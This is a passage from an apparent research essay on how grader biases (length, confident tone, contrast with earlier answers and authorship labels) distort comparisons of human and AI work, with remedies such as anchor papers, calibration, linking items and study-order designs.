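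Some practitioners suggested scheduling the aided and unaided groups at different times so that participants cannot share tips. This could worsen the other kind of interference, which occurs during grading. If graders mark answers as they arrive, they will read most of one group's work before the other's, and an aided group that goes first could set the standard for the unaided group. To prevent this, the researchers would have to hold back all the answers until the second group had finished, then shuffle them before grading.

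Comparisons between trials can have the same problem even if each trial is well run. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that repeating a study six months later is difficult because participants will have become more familiar with LLMs. Graders will also have become more familiar with them. Suppose one group of graders marks unaided answers this year and a new group marks aided answers next year. If the new graders have spent the year reading chatbot reports at work, they may be stricter, which would make the measured uplift too small.

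Outsiders often cannot check for any of this. The list of challenges also includes documentation. One practitioner complained that model cards, the reports developers publish about their models, often omit basic facts such as how long participants had for the task. Readers of such a card are also unlikely to learn whether the same graders scored both groups, or which group's answers they read first.

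## Experiments that vary length, tone or the stated author

Short human answers can lose marks in these comparisons even if graders' standards have not changed. Graders may like long answers, trust confident ones or favour one kind of author. Researchers have tested all three possibilities and found a strong preference for length, which seems to exist before graders have read much AI output.

### How much length is worth

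Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 everyday questions in about 100 words and again in about 50. GPT-4 also wrote versions with planted factual errors or bad English, which made 12 kinds of answer in all. Crowd workers and 20 experts, who each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, then chose between pairs of answers. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If one kind of answer has a rating d points above another's, its expected share of wins, counting a tie as half a win, is

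1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Crowd workers' choices gave correct long answers a rating of 1091 and correct short ones 970, which means they should prefer the long answer about 67 percent of the time. Experts' choices gave ratings of 1162 and 1029, or about 68 percent. Crowd workers even slightly preferred long answers with several major errors (1025) to short correct ones. Experts rated those long answers much lower (892), but they rated long answers with about three minor errors (1024) about as highly as short answers with none. The expert ratings are rough because they come from only 200 choices, or about 33 for each kind of answer. Wu and Aji note that the grading criteria included the level of detail, so the instructions favoured longer answers.

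The experts also tended to prefer the second answer in a pair. Wu and Aji are inconsistent about crowd workers, describing them as almost unbiased in the introduction but reporting a clear preference for the first answer in the analysis. They prepared every pair in both orders, so position is unlikely to explain the preference for length. But if a study always showed the human answer second, experts who favor the second answer would give it a small advantage, which could hide a contrast effect.

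Lawyers also favour length when they judge professional work. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. The better document was nearly always longer, so 12 of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again with the lengths reversed. The "excellent" document stayed the same, and the model wrote a new, longer version of the weaker one at the same lower level of quality. For example, if the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one had 700, the new version had about 1,300.

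The lawyers had preferred the excellent document in 70.3 percent of these pairs. After the reversal, they preferred it in only 43.7 percent. Suppose that its better content adds q percentage points to an even 50, and that being the longer document adds l points while being the shorter one costs l points. Then

50 + q + l = 70.3

50 + q − l = 43.7

This gives l = 13.3 and q = 7.0, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the excellent document's original 20.3-point lead. Yang and colleagues caution that this isn't necessarily a bias, because a longer legal document may cover more exceptions. The new rival documents may also have been better than the old ones, not just longer.

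The size of the gap in length seemed to matter little. In the original comparisons, the lawyers preferred the better document in 64.0 percent of the pairs with the smallest gaps and in 65.7 percent of those with the largest. If the same is true of human work, cutting a model's answers from three pages to one may not do much to improve the grade of a half-page human answer, because the human answer would still be shorter.

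Ordinary chatbot users also rate longer answers higher. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared ratings of AI answers while holding constant the prompt, the model and the answer's position. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, compared with 1.93 for the same increase in lists and headings. Replacing a human grader with an automated one would not solve the problem. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical evaluation with AI models as judges, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rubric score 0.59 points higher.

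### When extra words do not help

Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers preferred longer answers only until the text became repetitive. Serious errors can also outweigh length. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three doctors compared answers to 70 questions that hospital staff had sent to a drug information centre in Hannover, Germany. The centre's answers had a median length of 77 words and ChatGPT's had 186, yet each doctor preferred the centre's answer in at least 97 percent of cases. ChatGPT, running the old GPT-3.5 model, made dangerous mistakes, such as describing Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. The most experienced doctor found factual errors in 56 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 17 percent of the centre's.

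A preference for length matters most when the answers are otherwise close in quality, or when the grader cannot easily find the mistakes. Current models make far fewer obvious mistakes than GPT-3.5 did, so length may now influence experts' choices more.

The best way to test the effect of length would be to give human and AI answers the same length. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with advice from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. Raters who give advice at work, such as teachers and fitness coaches, preferred replies from GPT-4o, which averaged 191 words, to the forum's top-voted comments, which averaged 113. When a model revised the human comments to an average of 317 words, they became competitive with the AI advice. Revisions that kept them near 120 words ranked lowest.

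The longer revisions also changed the content, so length may not explain their popularity. Still, the result fits the study at the Israeli hospital, where all the answers were similar in length and physicians rated the human ones at least as highly as the AI ones. Neither study varied length alone, which is hard to do with real answers because extra words usually add content.

### Who the writer expects to please

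The length of human work depends partly on who the writer thinks will read it. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs. They told about half the workers that ChatGPT would judge the captions and the rest that a person would. In both groups, a caption earned a bonus if it ranked in the top 30 percent for its photograph.

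Workers who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters compared with 229. They also spent less time on each caption and pasted in text about twice as often. ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded every caption from 0 to 9. ChatGPT gave lower grades to the workers who had expected it to judge them (6.05 compared with 6.32), while the students gave them slightly higher grades (5.07 compared with 4.97).

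The students gave higher grades to captions written for ChatGPT, but the difference reversed once Almog and colleagues took length into account. An extra 100 characters was associated with about one more point from the students and half a point more from ChatGPT. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer, so they should have earned about 0.22 more points from the students, but they earned 0.10 more. At equal length, they were about 0.12 points worse. Across several ways of grading, their quality at equal length was lower by 12 to 21 percent of a standard deviation.

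Adjusting for length this way could exaggerate the difference in quality, because Almog and colleagues assigned the judge at random but the workers chose how much to write. A worker who writes a long caption for a human judge may be unusually diligent, while one who writes the same amount for ChatGPT may be typical of that group. When the researchers separated captions with pasted text from those without, the students' grades no longer differed significantly between the two groups.

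Almog and colleagues suspect that workers kept captions short for human judges because they expected people to like concise writing. If so, the workers guessed wrong, because the students rewarded length more than ChatGPT did. The hydrologist's colleague might likewise write half a page to save a busy expert's time, when he could easily have written two. His low score would then partly reflect a wrong guess about the grader. A study that told its human participants how much detail the graders wanted might record a higher human baseline.

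### Confident wording and missed errors

A confident tone can also raise a mark, because it makes mistakes harder to notice. Hosking and colleagues asked models to answer the same kinds of request in different tones, one authoritative and persuasive, another cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers flagged the errors they saw, and the researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

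| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The authoritative answers had the most factual errors, but crowd workers thought they had the fewest. In the authoritative answers, workers reported errors about one-eleventh as often as the researchers did, compared with more than half as often in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors. The researchers acknowledge that their checks only estimate the true error rates, but a few disputed cases are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

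Answers that seemed more assertive also got higher marks for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Confidence may have raised the marks, or better answers may have sounded more confident. But if graders miss errors in confident text, they will probably overrate it.

Specialists often hedge because they know what the available information can't tell them. The hydrologist's colleague advises drilling further from the shore only "if the salt persists". A grader who has seen a model recommend a drilling site without reservations may read this as a lack of knowledge. Experts in Wu and Aji's study penalised factual errors more heavily than crowd workers did, and an experienced hydrologist should be better than a crowd worker at spotting a confident mistake about groundwater. But much of a long answer may be outside her specialty.

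### Whether graders recognise AI text

Graders can favour or punish an author only if they have some idea who the author is. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-made content from human work. Only two of the 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly better than guessing. People classified personal statements, essays and academic manuscripts correctly about 58 percent of the time. In some studies, evaluators mistook AI documents for human ones and rated them as better.

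These figures probably understate how well some graders can do. Ramos calculated the uncertainty of each estimate from the number of judges, regardless of how many texts each one read. In one study, two admissions raters identified AI-written personal statements with 97 and 99 percent accuracy, but with only two raters the estimate did not count as clearly better than guessing. The same would be true of the Hannover study, whose three evaluators were supposed to be blind to the source but recognised ChatGPT's answers in 98.6 to 100 percent of cases. With three people, even a perfect score gives a 95 percent interval that begins at about 44 percent.

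The Hannover study made ChatGPT's answers easy to recognize. The evaluators saw both answers to each question together, ChatGPT's were much longer, and the evaluators read 70 pairs, which was ample for learning its style. Experts who grade many deliverables from a few models are in a similar position. Telling people that AI may be involved also seems to help them recognize it. In one study in Ramos's review, participants distinguished chatbots from people with 85 percent accuracy if they had been warned that they might be talking to a chatbot, and with 52 percent accuracy if they had not.

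Recognising AI output does not always affect marks in the same direction. Kumar and colleagues' raters identified the AI advice as AI-made more readily than the human advice, yet still preferred it. The Hannover evaluators recognised ChatGPT's answers and preferred the physicians'. These evaluators had also co-written the study and were all doctors, so they may have had some loyalty to their profession. The errors in ChatGPT's answers probably explain their preference better, but the study cannot rule out loyalty because the evaluators nearly always knew which answer was which.

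### True and false labels

Researchers can isolate the effect of a label by putting different names on the same work. Many of these studies concern art, where an AI label usually lowers the rating. Agudo, Arrese and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork*, showed all participants the same AI-made piece but told half of them that a person had made it. Those who thought AI had made it rated its quality lower. Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, found the same effect when they showed AI-made pictures to 470 Americans. According to *Where does the bias begin?* (2026), audiences remain negative about AI art even though people who evaluate it blind find artistic value in it.

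Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, also tested whether an AI label on one painting changes how people rate the next, human-labelled one. In two of their experiments, participants rated two paintings in turn. The first was labelled as either AI or human work, and the second was labelled as human work in the groups compared here. In one experiment, the second painting scored 4.85 for creativity after an AI-labelled painting and 4.62 after a human-labelled one. In the other, which used more images and a representative sample of Americans, the scores were 5.14 and 4.95.

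Seeing work with an AI label made human art look slightly better, whereas reading AI output is supposed to make the half page look worse. Contrast could explain both, with the direction depending on how good the grader thinks the AI work is. Participants rated the first painting as less creative when it had an AI label, so it would have set a low standard for the second. If the hydrologist thinks the model's answers are excellent, they would set a high standard for her colleague's.

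The label may also have made people think about human effort. In a later experiment, participants estimated how much of a painting made jointly by an artist and an AI program was the artist's work. They said 54 percent after seeing a painting labelled as AI-made and 37 percent after seeing one labelled as human-made. This is also a contrast effect, but it concerns how human the work seemed, which need not depend on its quality.

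These results help resolve the earlier disagreement about whether a label encourages contrast or stops people from comparing. Horton and colleagues' participants evidently compared paintings across the two labels, as Schwarz and Bless's theory predicts. But the researchers had chosen paintings of similar quality for some of the experiments, so we can learn little from the results about AI work that is far better than the human work beside it. Cogan and colleagues' findings imply that contrast would not occur in that case.

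Side-by-side comparison can also strengthen the bias against AI-labelled work. Participants who saw both labels in one session rated AI-labelled images lower on all eight qualities, including colour and complexity. When each group saw only one kind of label, or none, the AI label most clearly lowered ratings of how skilful and expensive the images seemed.

The participants in these experiments were members of the public, and people may care more about the human origin of a painting than of advice about a well. Horton also suggests, in a Columbia Business School article, that the opposite effect could occur. He recalls that chess computers made grandmasters seem less skilled, and suggests that machines could similarly lower the perceived value of human art until "a new bar is set" for artists.

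### A taste for length or a shifted standard

Most of the experiments on length show that longer answers get better marks, which would happen whether graders have a stable taste for length or judge length by what they have just read. A simple model shows why:

s = q + aL + c(L − M)

Here s is the score, q is the score the content deserves, L is the answer's length in pages, and M is the average length of the answers the grader has recently read. The number a measures the grader's stable preference for length, and c measures how much the grader rewards an answer for being longer than M.

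Suppose a and c are both 0.4. When M stays the same, each extra page adds 0.8 points. A grader with a = 0.8 and c = 0 would also add 0.8 points per page, so comparing long answers with short ones would not distinguish the two graders. If M rises from half a page to three pages, the first grader takes one point off the half-page answer (0.4 × 2.5), while the second grader's mark stays the same.

There is fairly good evidence that graders have a stable taste, which is the only thing that should affect the first answer they mark. The large effect of length in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* comes from the first turn of people's conversations, and in the German health survey the physiotherapist's short reply came first and still scored poorly. None of these experiments measured c, which would require giving the same short answer to some graders who had read long answers and others who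 had read short ones. The first answer is also an imperfect baseline, because a grader who uses chatbots every day may already have a high M.

A guess about the author complicates the test. If the hydrologist recognises the AI style only after several answers, her mark could change after exposure even though her standard has not moved. Another group of graders could read human answers that are as long and as good as the AI ones. The explanations predict different results:

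| Explanation | Half page marked first | Half page after long AI answers | Half page after equally long, equally good human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable taste for length | Low | Equally low | Equally low |
| Shifted standard | No special penalty | Lower | Lower |
| Guess about the author | Little effect | Higher or lower | Little effect |

More than one explanation may be true, in which case the half page's grade would start low and then fall further. The hydrologist could also learn something about wells from the long human answers. To rule this out, the researchers could use long answers to a different question, so that she sees how much other people write without learning anything about salt.

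## Reference examples and calibration sessions

If a grader's standard depends on what she has read, researchers can try to control it by choosing what she reads first. Examination boards do this with reference examples, often called anchor papers, which are sample answers that experts have already marked. Graders study these and practise marking other answers before they start grading. Whether this would protect the half-page answer depends on which examples the researchers choose and how well those examples keep a grader's standard from shifting.

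### How scored examples fix a scale

In the early twentieth century, some teachers marked an essay by finding its place in a set of essays ranked from best to worst, as Haswell and Elliot (2019) recount in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*. From 1940, the English county of Devon instead had four teachers read each school entrance essay quickly, without examples, and averaged their marks. Averaging evens out differences between graders, but it can't correct a shift they all share. American testing programmes came to prefer training graders, with scoring guides, anchor essays and rules for settling large disagreements.

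*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) describes a recent version of this training, used for English tests that about 1.7 million American pupils took in 2017. The study covers short answers scored 0, 1 or 2. Raters learned the rubric, studied anchor answers that illustrated each score, then scored practice answers and received feedback. They had two chances to qualify by matching the experts' scores on at least seven answers in a set of ten, with no score off by two points.

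Checks continued during the real scoring. Experts had already scored about one in twenty of the answers, and raters couldn't tell which. Fifteen percent of the answers went to two raters, who scored them independently, and supervisors reread some of the work of raters whose results looked doubtful.

Reference examples show graders how to apply a rubric's general terms. If a hydrologist's rubric reserves an 8 for "sound and complete advice", she still has to decide how much detail counts as complete, and reading four long AI answers could change her mind. A sample answer already marked 8 gives her a fixed level of detail to compare with.

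### How well trained graders keep to a standard

The 1,329 raters in the American programme gave 644,670 scores to the hidden answers, and on average differed from the experts by 0.15 points. Differences between raters explained about 3 percent of the variation in accuracy, while differences between the answers explained 22 percent. Average accuracy did not change over the scoring period, although individual raters were more accurate on some days than others. Raters with more experience or higher degrees were no more accurate.

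This suggests that training can keep a large group close to a chosen standard, at least for short pieces of school writing on a three-point scale. A specialist who marks advice from 0 to 10 has more room to disagree. Accuracy here means agreement with the experts, so the hidden answers can't reveal a fault in the experts' standard.

A ten-answer test also lets many weak raters pass. Someone who matches the experts on only 60 percent of answers has a 38 percent chance of matching them on at least seven of the ten. With two attempts, the chance of passing is about 62 percent, leaving aside the rule about two-point errors.

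Feedback can make graders overcorrect. Meadows and Billington describe English examiners who seemed lenient in early checks and severe in later ones, or the reverse, perhaps because they had overcompensated after the first check. If a supervisor tells the hydrologist that she is too hard on short answers, she may start to mark them too generously.

It is also unclear what makes training work. AlphaPlus' *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a review for England's examinations regulator, analysed 76 studies in detail and called the evidence on particular features of training "neither coherent nor strong". Some programmes brought markers into closer agreement, while one for health professionals' English tests had no more effect than chance. Markers' opinions of the training were a poor guide to whether it helped them, because in at least one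 study those who benefited disliked it and those who did not benefit liked it.

The effects of calibration seem to last for a few days of continuous work. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, 46 experienced raters each scored up to 630 essays from an American graduate admissions test. Calibration on the first day still influenced their scoring at least three scoring days later. But Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018), in *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, found that raters on the same test became less accurate as more days passed between sessions. A team that grades AI answers in March and human answers in May should therefore repeat calibration in May, using the same examples.

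### Model essays and contrast effects

Accurate scoring on average doesn't show that reference examples prevent contrast effects. In a well-mixed pile, some answers follow strong work and others follow weak work, so small errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

In 1984, Hughes and Keeling tested whether giving markers model essays to use while marking would remove the effect, after strict guidelines and explicit warnings had failed. According to Meadows and Billington, marks still depended on the quality of the other essays. Hughes and Keeling concluded that such effects may be "an unavoidable concomitant of essay scoring" where written expression is the main thing being marked. Meadows and Billington do not give the size of the remaining effect, so the model essays may have reduced it.

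Marked examples might work better in subjects where factual accuracy matters more than expression, such as advice about a salty well. The science teachers in Spear's study showed a contrast effect even when grading factual reports, so factual content alone doesn't prevent it. But a grader with a marked example can at least check whether the answer being graded identifies the same cause of the salt as the example does.

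Parducci's formula also implies that examples should help. The table shows how the grader would rate the answer of quality 6, on the scale from 1 to 7, if she studied one example of quality 0 and one of quality 10 before grading the same five human answers of quality 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7.

| | Before the AI answers | After three AI answers | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5.65 | 3.79 | 1.86 |
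| Examples of quality 0 and 10 | 4.80 | 4.13 | 0.67 |

The two examples remove nearly two-thirds of the fall, because the grader has seen the full range of quality before the AI answers arrive. They also lower her first rating from 5.65 to 4.80, because the strong example has the same effect as a strong AI answer, only earlier. Scores from before and after the AI answers become easier to compare, but the level of all the scores now depends on which examples someone picked.

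The model answers may have failed to remove the effect in 1984 partly because markers seldom look back at them. Vaughan's raters kept comparing each essay with the previous one. AlphaPlus also reports evidence that markers of national English tests for younger secondary pupils worked mainly from written descriptions of each level and only occasionally checked the sample answers. Researchers could ask graders to name the example closest to each answer before marking it, so that they at least consult the examples.

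### Different examples can change the ranking

*The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009) tested what happens when raters use the same rubric with different examples. Raters scored one set of pupils' writing using anchor papers either from the pupils' own grade or from three grade levels. Both the level of the scores and the rank order of the pupils differed between the two conditions.

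The researchers presumed that the anchors caused this, because the two groups of raters did not seem to differ in overall severity, and a uniformly harsher group would have lowered everyone's scores without changing the order. The groups could still have valued different qualities for some other reason. If the anchors were the cause, the choice of examples can change the order of scores as well as make a scale stricter. Researchers could correct a uniform drop by adding the same number to every score, but that would not restore the order.

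An invented case shows how this could happen with length. Suppose a good answer about the well needs six essential points. Graders see two examples: a three-page answer with all six points, marked 9, and a one-page answer with three points, marked 4. At least two rules fit these marks exactly:

s = (5/3)P − 1

s = 2.5L + 1.5

Here s is the score, P is the number of essential points and L is the length in pages. A half page with all six points earns a 9 under the first rule, which depends only on points, and 2.75 under the second, which depends only on length.

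A grader who averages the two rules gives the half-page answer about 5.9. She gives about 6.1 to a two-page answer with only four points, so the less complete answer gets the higher mark. Both examples were marked correctly, but she couldn't tell from them which difference had earned the extra five marks. A third example, half a page long with all six points and a mark of 9, would fit only the first rule.

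If every good example is long and every poor one is short, graders can't tell from the examples whether length counts. Written reasons for each mark would leave them less to guess.

The choice of examples can also improve marking. AlphaPlus describes a 2011 experiment by Xi and Mollaun on the speaking section of the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. All the markers spoke English and at least one Indian language. Some had training that used more sample recordings from native speakers of Indian languages, which improved their marking significantly more than regular training did. Graders who will mark both AI and human answers may likewise need examples of both.

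### What recent AI studies showed their graders

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* used two example essays, a strong one that scored from 6 to 9 across the dimensions and a weaker one that scored from 4 to 8. Graders therefore had no example of a score below 4 or of a 10. The examples were two of the seven texts each grader read for the task, so any peculiarity in them could have had a large influence.

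The study also used an AI grader, Claude Fable 5.1, and gave it the same two essays with the same scores and reasons. The main results average the human and AI marks. Sharing the examples gives both kinds of grader a common scale, but a badly chosen example could mislead both in the same way.

If the strong example resembled AI writing, it could have favoured the students who had used AI for their first essay. AI access raised the quality of those essays by 0.34 standard deviations. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, the group that had used it still scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, even though a detector no longer flagged more of its text as AI-generated. A preference for AI-like style is therefore unlikely to explain the later gain. Most essays were also 300 to 500 words long, which left little room for length differences as large as half a page versus three pages.

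In *Evaluating the reliability, quality, and readability of AI-generated patient education*, Koluman, Aloglu Ciftci and colleagues (2026) calibrated their graders on AI output alone. Three orthopaedic surgeons practised on sample AI answers, which the team left out of the analysis, before rating answers from ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to 20 patients' questions about bunions. The surgeons then agreed closely, with coefficients from 0.79 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement.

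Calibrating on AI answers was sensible for a study that graded only AI answers, but the study can't tell us how such a calibration affects marks for human work. Suppose the surgeons had then graded a colleague's four-sentence answer about when a bunion needs surgery. They would have worked out what each score meant by looking at AI answers. The scoring criteria included completeness and level of detail, and a 7, the highest mark, described "highly accurate, comprehensive" information. The colleague's answer might have lost marks for being brief even if the surgeons had read it before any of the AI answers in the main study. All three would probably have taken off similar marks because they had calibrated together, so their close agreement would not have revealed the problem.

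*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) offers some evidence of how much a few examples can change what people look for. In the study, crowd workers judged whether people or GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, had written short stories, news articles and recipes. Without training, workers were right 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Other workers first received written instructions, practised on three texts with the answers explained, or practised in the same way on three pairs of human and machine texts.

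Practice on three single texts worked best, but it raised accuracy only to 55 percent, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. It had a larger effect on how people judged. In a sample of workers' comments, the share about content rose from 25 to 50 percent, while the share about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47 to 33 percent. Workers' confidence also rose by far more than their accuracy, and they said "definitely" in about 65 percent of their answers, compared with 50 percent without training.

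Clark and colleagues recommend training with examples because it gives people a more realistic idea of how good machine text can be and how carefully they need to read. Their workers guessed who wrote a text but did not grade its quality, so the study cannot show whether those higher expectations would affect how people grade human work. Three examples from a current model would presumably raise expectations further than the GPT-3 examples did.

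### Choosing a balanced set

A balanced set for the well question would include short and long answers at every level of quality, and both AI and human answers at every level. Six examples would be enough for a start:

| Mark out of 10 | Length | Writer | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Half a page | Person | Every essential point, briefly stated |
| 10 | Three pages | AI model | Every essential point, with useful detail |
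| 6 | Half a page | AI model | Sound advice, but no test to rule out road salt |
| 6 | Three pages | Person | The same omission, with a long background section |
| 2 | Half a page | Person | The wrong cause and harmful advice |
| 2 | Three pages | AI model | The same mistakes, with headings and a table |

The short answer with full marks is the most important example for the hydrologist's colleague, because it shows that half a page can be enough. The long answer with a 2 shows that neat presentation doesn't make up for a mistake. Ideally, half the human answers would be long, but a set of six examples can't do that and also cover all three marks evenly. Twelve examples could include every combination of mark, length and writer.

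The examples should come with the principle behind the marks, for instance that extra material earns credit only if it would help the owner decide what to do. Some of the research AlphaPlus reviewed supports stating such a principle over trying to anticipate every possible answer. Without the principle, graders may just match answers to examples by length and layout.

The standard of whoever marks the examples can shift too. If a panel reads AI answers before it scores the samples, it may pass a stricter standard on to every grader. Half the panel could score the short samples first and the other half the long ones first, and then they could discuss any differences. If the panel can't find or write a half page that deserves a 10, perhaps the task needs more than half a page. The researchers should then tell the human participants so before they write.

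Good examples can also teach graders something useful before they start grading. If the samples had mentioned the test for road salt, the hydrologist would have applied that knowledge to every answer.

Graders may need more practice with the long samples than the short ones. *Features of difficult-to-score essays* (2016) found that shorter essays were easier to score accurately, and that variety of vocabulary also affected difficulty. A grader who finds long answers hard to judge may rely more on their appearance.

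Even a balanced set of examples needs later checks, given what happened with the model essays in 1984. The American programme's rate of one hidden answer in twenty is too low for a small study, since a specialist who marks 40 answers would see only two. A team could instead take several short answers that its panel had given full marks and hide them throughout the session. If the hydrologist gives the early ones a 10 and the later ones an 8, her grading has become stricter despite the examples.

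## Study designs and statistical corrections

Hidden check answers can show that the hydrologist has become stricter, but they don't fix the marks she has already given. Researchers can limit the problem beforehand by choosing who reads what and in which order, or correct the marks afterwards with statistics. Neither approach works in every study. A simple calculation shows why order matters so much.

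### How order changes the gap

Suppose every human answer has a true quality of 6 and every AI answer a true quality of 7. The grader compares each answer with the one before it:

score = quality + 0.3 × (quality − quality of the item before)

Suppose human answers deserve a 6 and AI answers a 7, and graders shift each score by 0.3 times the difference between what that answer and the previous one deserve. If human and AI answers strictly alternate, each human answer follows an AI answer and scores 6 + 0.3 × (6 − 7) = 5.7. Each AI answer follows a human answer and scores 7 + 0.3 × (7 − 6) = 7.3. The measured gap is 1.6, although the true gap is 1.

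When graders read equal numbers of human and AI answers in random order, half the human answers follow another human answer and score 6. The other half follow an AI answer and score 5.7, so human answers average 5.85. AI answers average 7.15, and the gap is 1.3. If one group of graders reads only human answers and another reads only AI answers, no grader compares the two kinds, so the averages are 6 and 7 and the gap is 1.

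In a random order, neither kind of answer tends to come earlier, and both follow the same mix of answers. This does not remove the inflation, because AI answers are still better than the answer before them more often than human answers are. Changing the proportions doesn't help either. If three-quarters of the pile is AI output, human answers average 5.775 and AI answers 7.075, so the gap is still 1.3.

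The weight of 0.3 is only an illustration. Among performances that the 61 clinicians saw first, a good one scored 0.81 points higher than a borderline one. Seeing a good performance beforehand lowered the borderline one's score by 0.59 points, which implies a weight of about 0.7 (0.59 / 0.81). The Keele examination showed no contrast effect, which implies a weight near zero.

The gap also depends on the form of the rule. Perhaps a strong answer simply takes points off whatever comes next, however good that is:

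score = quality − 0.3 × (quality of the item before − 6.5)

Here 6.5 is the quality the grader expects. The two rules give different gaps for the same order:

| Order of the work | Gap if graders compare neighbouring answers | Gap if strong work just lowers the next mark |
|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Random mixture | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Separate groups of graders | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Under the second rule, shuffling all the work into one long pile measures the gap correctly, while separate groups understate it. Nobody knows which rule describes experts better. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers scored five items in all 120 possible orders. The two worst items received lower scores the later they appeared, while the best received somewhat higher ones. Both rules predict this, because in a set of five the worst item can only follow better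 ones. A clearer test would have some graders mark only one answer each and others mark a random mixture. If the gap were larger in the mixture, graders would be exaggerating differences between neighbouring answers.

### Separate groups need some answers in common

When separate groups grade the human and AI answers, each group may also fit the scale to the range of answers it sees, as range-frequency theory predicts. Suppose the human answers are spread evenly in quality from 4 to 8 and the AI answers from 5 to 9. If each group gives its worst answer a 4 and its best an 8, both sets will average 6, hiding the true gap of 1.

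Examination researchers have the same difficulty when different examiners see entirely different students. *Determining the influence of different linking patterns* calls such designs "fully nested". They leave the scores from different groups unlinked, so a low average could mean weak students or harsh examiners.

Researchers solve this with linking items, a few answers that both groups grade without being told which ones are shared. In the example, the human group marks a linking answer of quality 6 as a 6, while the AI group marks it as a 5. Adding one point to all the AI group's marks restores the gap. One linking answer is enough here only because both groups spread their marks equally widely. If one group used a narrower part of the scale, the researchers would need linking answers at several levels of quality.

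Contrast affects the linking answers too. Under the first rule, a linking answer of quality 6 scores 6 among human answers and 5.7 among AI answers. Adding 0.3 to the AI marks gives a gap of 1.3, the same as in a random mixture. Under the second rule, the same correction raises the gap from 0.7 to the true 1.0. Linking therefore puts both groups on one standard, but it can't correct for graders exaggerating differences.

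### What each design fixes and leaves

| Design | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Human work first | AI answers in the study cannot lower the human marks | Drift between the two halves, and any effect of the human work on the AI marks |
| Separate groups of graders | No grader compares human work with the study's AI output | Different severity and stretched scales, unless the groups share linking answers |
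| Breaks between sessions | Tiredness, and perhaps the memory of recent answers | Lasting changes in standard |
| Repeated check answers | Uncertainty about whether and when marks shifted | The shift itself |
| Pairwise comparison | A general rise in strictness | Changes in priorities, and contrast within each pair |
| Task-specific rubric | Vague criteria that graders would fill in from recent reading | Judgements of clarity and depth, where earlier work can still matter |

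The simplest way to protect the human baseline is to have graders mark the human work before they see any AI output. This order is less suitable for measuring the gap between human and AI marks. The Keele examiners gave the same videos lower marks late in a session, and similar drift here would lower only the AI marks. Yeates and colleagues suggest moving students between early and late slots on different days so that drift doesn't always hurt the same people. A study of AI could likewise have half its graders start with human work and half with AI output. Only the graders who started with human work would supply the human baseline, and comparing the two groups would show how much order matters.

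Giving each grader a different random order may make graders disagree more. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), people scored how subjective texts were, and each person saw the texts in a different order. One of them noticed giving lower scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. Because the same text came after different texts for different people, this effect may explain some of their disagreement. Researchers who see only the disagreement might attribute it to careless grading.

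Showing every grader the items in the same order removes disagreement caused by order but gives every grader the same bias. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021), a survey of how researchers evaluate machine-written text, recommends either shuffling the order or keeping it constant. It also warns that a mediocre system can look much better beside bad ones, and reports that almost none of the surveyed papers discussed this. A constant order would give the mediocre system that advantage with every grader.

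Researchers can also let graders change earlier marks. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a method for rating several translations at once, allows this and also shuffles the documents. If a hydrologist grading answers decides at noon that every answer needs a test for road salt, she can apply that requirement to the morning's answers too. Her marks will then be more consistent, but they will all reflect her final standard.

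Breaks are less reliable than they seem, because anchoring can persist even when raters answer other questions in between, and raters may be less accurate after a long gap. Dev and colleagues point out that pairwise comparison is of little use when there is no second answer to compare or when researchers need to know how much better one answer is. If the well's owner learns only that the AI report is better, they still don't know whether the human report is good enough.

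A rubric written for the task leaves less to the grader's judgment. Instead of asking for a "complete" answer, it might require the cause of the salt, a pumping limit and a testing schedule. However, even strict guidelines did not protect essay markers from bias. Someone who writes the rubric after reading three-page AI answers may also require everything that a three-page answer contains.

### Correcting for a severe grader

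Statistical corrections usually begin with the grader's average. Researchers can standardise each mark x, as translation evaluators do, and then convert it back to the original scale:

x′ = M + S × (x − μ) / σ

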